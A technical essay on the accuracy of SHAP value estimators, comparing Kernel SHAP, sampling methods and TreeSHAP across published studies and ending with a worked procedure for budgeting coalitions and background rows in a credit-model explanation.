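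The earlier model $f(x) = x_1$ has two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8. At $(1,1)$, the conditional value of feature 1 is 0.6 and its marginal value is 1, so using the wrong value function gives an error of 0.4. With $K$ background rows, Kernel SHAP returns 1 minus the average of $x_1$ in those rows, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt K$. Two features have only four coalitions, so coalition sampling adds no error. With 100 rows, the standard error is 0.1 and the estimate will usually be between 0.8 and 1.2. More model evaluations can't bring it closer to 0.6.

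The error from feature selection can be just as persistent. In the earlier example, the default setting gave 20 of 30 equally important features a value of 0.

| Source of error | Effect of more coalitions | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong value function | none | estimating the right one |
| Too few background rows | none | more rows (error falls as $1/\sqrt K$) |
| Too few coalitions | error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ | a larger budget or a better estimator |
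| Feature selection | may improve the choice of features, but the others still get zero | turning selection off |

Someone who wants marginal values can ignore the first row. Nearly all studies that compare estimators fix the value function and the background data in advance, so they measure only the third row.

### Exact values to test against

To measure the error from sampling coalitions, we need the exact Shapley values for the same value function and background rows. With up to about a dozen features, we can evaluate every coalition. With more features, researchers usually explain a tree ensemble, because Interventional TreeSHAP can compute its marginal Shapley values exactly. The algorithm computes each leaf's contribution to each feature's Shapley value, in time proportional to the size of the trees and the number of background rows.

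Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the other common version, would be the wrong reference because it uses a different value function. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Mayer and Wüthrich warn that TreeSHAP usually gives different results from sampled feature orders and Kernel SHAP. We would expect different results from the path-dependent version, but not from the interventional one with the same background rows.

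Exact values are also available for some models that aren't trees. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) computes them for models such as support vector regression with a Gaussian kernel. In its tests, the number of samples needed by a regression estimator like Kernel SHAP grew sharply with the number of features.

### Estimators at equal budgets

In a small test in their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained one input for each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. They estimated the value of a single feature in each tree 200 times at each sample size and plotted the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than Shapley sampling for the same accuracy. LIME's values could differ considerably from the SHAP values.

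The test favoured Kernel SHAP. Lundberg and Lee fitted the regression with a debiased lasso, which looks for a small set of features that matter, and only three features mattered in the second tree. Their version of Shapley sampling estimated each feature separately, so it couldn't reuse model evaluations across features. The test also covered only one feature of one input, which is very little evidence about either method.

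Chen and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2022. They trained boosted ensembles of 100 trees on three datasets: diabetes progression (442 patients, 10 features), five-year mortality in the NHANES health survey (14,264 people, 79 features) and the number of comments on a blog post (52,397 posts, 280 features). For each model they explained one prediction with one background row, ran every estimator 100 times at each budget, and compared the results with Interventional TreeSHAP. This table gives the mean squared errors with 10,000 sampled coalitions, which I have added up from their separate figures for squared bias and variance:

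| Method | Diabetes, 10 features | NHANES, 79 | Blog, 280 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.79 | 0.017 | 10,718 |
| Kernel SHAP, paired | 0.60 | 0.0021 | 831 |
| Walks | 1.15 | 0.016 | 2,705 |
| Walks with reversed orders | 1.09 | 0.0028 | 890 |
| Separate sampling | 2.61 | 0.030 | 5,293 |
| Separate sampling, adaptive | 2.11 | 0.010 | 703 |
| Owen sampling by feature, adaptive | 1.90 | 0.0071 | 500 |

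The three models have different output units, so errors can be compared only within a column. Paired Kernel SHAP converged fastest on the first two datasets, and the two adaptive methods converged fastest on the blog data.

The diabetes column is a poor basis for choosing an estimator, because with 10 features, 1,024 evaluations give the exact answer. The versions in this test drew coalitions at random without checking for repeats, so paired Kernel SHAP still had an error of 0.06 after 100,000 draws. The package avoids this by listing small and large coalitions.

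### Why the best estimator changes

A model with hundreds of features usually makes little or no use of most of them. In Shapley sampling with one background row, every draw for a feature the model does not use gives exactly 0, which is the correct value. In Kernel SHAP, that feature's coefficient picks up some of the misfit caused by other features' interactions. Each of these errors may be small, but with 280 features there are many of them. This is probably why ordinary Kernel SHAP did better than walks on the diabetes data but had four times their error on the blog data.

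Adaptive sampling gains even more because it soon stops using evaluations on such features, as in Chen and colleagues' earlier test with 100 irrelevant features.

The budget also affects the ranking of the methods. On the blog data, separate sampling needs 560 evaluations to get one contribution for each feature, so it returned no estimates at a budget of 500. Paired Kernel SHAP returned estimates, but 500 coalitions make only 250 pairs, too few to determine 280 values with a fixed sum, and its error was over 500 million. With 1,000 coalitions, it was about as accurate as reversed walks. With 5,000, its error was 1,807, compared with 2,559 for adaptive separate sampling. With 10,000, adaptive separate sampling was more accurate.

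Interactions between features affect accuracy because pairing removes the noise from two-way interactions but not from all larger ones. Pairing reduced Kernel SHAP's error by a factor of 13 on the blog data and 8 on NHANES, but only 1.3 on the diabetes data. This suggests that interactions among three or more features caused much of the error in the estimates for the diabetes model. In the study of product-kernel models, Shapley sampling with 500 or 1,000 coalitions recovered fewer of the relevant features as the target function became more complicated.

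No single estimator is best, but pairing helped Kernel SHAP on all three datasets. Paired Kernel SHAP is a sensible default when we know little about the model, as long as the budget is several times the number of features.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two studies from 2026 compared existing estimators on very different problems. (A 2025 benchmark by Witter and others, who also propose estimators, put corrected trees, Leverage SHAP, Kernel SHAP and sampled feature orders at the top, according to Fumagalli and colleagues.)

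In *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026) explained neural networks that make predictions from whole relational databases. The features were the databases' columns, which numbered between 21 and 140. The value function measured how far the predictions moved, on average over a dataset, when typical values replaced the columns outside the coalition. They ran Kernel SHAP with 3,000 coalitions, and ran Shapley sampling until its estimates stopped changing noticeably. Kernel SHAP's estimates settled faster than Shapley sampling's, by a median factor of 37.

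The two methods often agreed perfectly on the most important columns but frequently ranked the less important ones differently. On some tasks they disagreed more generally. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues checked that both methods had converged and concluded that the differences came from the methods themselves.

I doubt this conclusion, because both methods are supposed to converge to the same Shapley values. An average over thousands of orders changes very little with each new order, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the average is accurate. The regression may also count the Shapley kernel twice, because in the printed formulas the kernel determines both how often a coalition is drawn and how much weight it gets afterwards. If the code does the same, this version of Kernel SHAP would estimate different values. The comparison included no exact values that could settle this.

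*Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) did have exact values, because it used only eight groups of features. It studied systems that feed predictions into an optimiser, and divided the value of the resulting decisions among the groups. Each estimator ran with 50 seeds. This table compares the overall rankings of the eight groups with the exact ranking:

| Method | Cost relative to exact calculation | Kendall's tau | Correct top group |
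| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 feature orders | 32.5% of the time | 0.929 | 96% |
| 32 feature orders | 51.2% of the time | 0.940 | 100% |
| Kernel SHAP, budget of 128 | half the evaluations | 0.946 | 100% |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Eight groups form 28 pairs, so a tau of 0.929 means that about one pair was in the wrong order. Reaching this accuracy took about three quarters of the time needed for the exact calculation, so with eight groups we might as well calculate the values exactly.

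### How many background rows

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured the error that background rows introduce into SHAP values for a neural network that predicts whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. They used Deep SHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the network's layers. Deep SHAP only approximates Shapley values, but it doesn't sample coalitions, so any difference between runs comes from the background rows. They drew 100 sets of background rows at each size and explained the predictions for 13,476 patients with each set.

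These are the variances for a few of the variables, added up over all the patients:

| Variable | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platelet count | 325 | 49 | 23 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 271 | 44 | 24 |
| Age | 153 | 22 | 11 |
| Heart rate | 27 | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Using ten times as many rows should cut the variance to a tenth, and for most variables it fell by at least that much. The figures for age correspond to a typical variation per patient of about 0.11 with 100 rows and 0.03 with 1,000. The network's output is a probability between 0 and 1, so a variation of 0.11 is large.

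Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by their total absolute SHAP values over all patients. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle, but the exact order changed between runs even with 1,000 rows. They recommend using as many rows as possible. We can time a run with 100 rows to estimate how many we have time for.

Summarising the background data with K-means makes the results more stable but not more accurate. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations based on 100 background rows with explanations based on the whole training set. For a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, the top three features differed by more than a threshold derived from randomly perturbed rankings in 6% of comparisons with random rows and 89% with K-means. The cluster centres are nearly the same in every run, so the explanations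 repeat the same error each time.

*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes a third option: choosing real rows that together resemble the full dataset as closely as possible. In the same test, the figure for this method was 16%, far better than K-means but no better than random rows.

### Whether the top features survive a rerun

People often read only the first few features of an explanation. Hwang and colleagues describe an applicant, Alice, whom a credit model rejects with high confidence. In one run of Kernel SHAP, her top three features are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the next run, on the same model and application, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

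In one experiment, each prediction was explained five times to measure how often the leading feature changed between runs. Each run used 100 new background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions. For one type of neural network, the leading feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs on two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs gave different leading features 42.9% of the time. Choosing the background rows by distribution compression reduced this to 32.0%.

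The Give Me Some Credit dataset has 10 features, so there are only 1,024 possible coalitions. The disagreement between runs should therefore come almost entirely from the background rows, and better ways of sampling coalitions would not have helped. The SHAP values changed very little between runs, but a tiny change can swap the ranks of two features with nearly equal values. This happened even for confident predictions.

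Feature selection can make the estimates vary even more between runs, because a feature near the cut-off may get a sizeable value in one run and exactly zero in the next. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) illustrates the instability of Kernel SHAP with explanations that keep only four features. It measures this instability by explaining each instance 20 times and comparing which features appear.

We can test whether a ranking is reliable before showing it to anyone. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, compare the leading feature with all the others. When the runner-up is its only serious rival, the leader passes if

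$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}} > z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of one sampled contribution, $n_i$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 1.96. If the leader passes, we test the second feature against everything below it, and continue until a feature fails. The ranks that passed are all correct with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. (People usually rank by absolute value, and the test works for that too.)

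Solving for the number of samples shows why close ranks are expensive. With $n$ samples for each feature, we need

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}\right)^2 \big(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big).$$

In the earlier three-feature example, features 1 and 2 have Shapley values of 6 and 4, and each has a variance of 8. About 15 samples per feature are enough to separate them. If the values were 6 and 5.9, separating them would take about 6,100 samples per feature.

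Goldwasser and Hooker tested the procedure on neural networks for five datasets with 12 to 30 features. They explained 30 inputs from each dataset, running Shapley sampling and Kernel SHAP 50 times each on every input. The error rate never exceeded $\alpha$ for any input, even though the theory requires independent estimates and Kernel SHAP's aren't. The test often confirmed only a few ranks. For more than a quarter of the inputs from the German Credit data, it couldn't confirm even the top feature at $\alpha = 0.05$. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, rising to two at $\alpha = 0.2$.

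We can't just keep sampling until the test passes, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker give two versions of the test that account for this. One uses a stricter threshold that stays valid however many times we run the test. The other discards the samples for the two features being tested and draws new ones.

If every estimate uses the same background rows, the test only measures how much the estimates vary with the choice of coalitions. A ranking can then pass the test even if it would change with different background rows.

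### A procedure for one explanation

Suppose a bank wants to explain a neural network's prediction for one loan applicant. The model has 30 features and returns the log-odds of default. (With a dozen features or fewer we would evaluate every coalition, and for a tree ensemble we would use Interventional TreeSHAP. In both cases only the background rows would need repeating.)

1. **Choose the value function.** The bank wants to know how the model uses the application form, so it chooses marginal values. When features are highly correlated, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing them with conditional values.

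2. **Turn off feature selection and run a pilot.** The bank starts with paired Kernel SHAP, 2,000 coalitions and 100 random background rows, which takes 200,000 model evaluations. It repeats this ten times with the same rows and new coalitions, then ten times with new rows as well. Suppose the standard deviation of a typical SHAP value is 0.020 in the first set and 0.082 in the second. Subtracting the variances gives a standard deviation of about 0.080 from the background rows alone.

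3. **Set the budget.** If the two sources of error are roughly independent, the variance with $n$ coalitions and $K$ rows is about $A/n + B/K$. The pilot gives $A = 0.020^2 \times 2{,}000 = 0.8$ and $B = 0.080^2 \times 100 = 0.64$. For a fixed number of model evaluations $T = nK$, the variance is lowest when

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{AT}{B}}, \qquad K = \sqrt{\frac{BT}{A}}.$$

With $T = 200{,}000$, this gives 500 coalitions and 400 rows. The standard deviation falls from 0.082 to 0.057 with the same number of model evaluations, because the pilot had used too many coalitions and too few rows.

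4. **Repeat with new seeds and new rows.** The bank runs the new settings ten times and averages the results. The background rows must change each time, otherwise every run repeats the same background error. It should also check that the coalitions really change, since Hwang and colleagues found that they couldn't control the package's coalition draws through the seed. None of this work is wasted, because the average also benefits from ten times as many rows.

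5. **Report intervals.** For ten runs with a standard deviation of $s$, a 95% interval is the average plus or minus $2.26\,s/\sqrt{10}$. With $s = 0.057$, that is plus or minus 0.04. If income averages 0.31 and credit history 0.27, their intervals are 0.27 to 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.31.

To check whether income ranks above credit history, the bank should subtract credit history's estimate from income's within each run, because the two estimates share the same coalitions and rows. If the ten differences average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.07, the interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.09. The bank can tell the applicant that both features raised the predicted risk, but not which one raised it more, because the interval includes zero. Halving the interval's width would take about 40 runs.

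These intervals account for the random choice of coalitions and background rows, but not for the choice of value function. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that any analysis report the type of Shapley value, the background data, the estimator, and evidence that the estimates have converged. For this applicant, the analysis would report marginal Shapley values, ten random background sets of 400 training rows each, paired Kernel SHAP with 500 coalitions per run and no feature selection, and the intervals.
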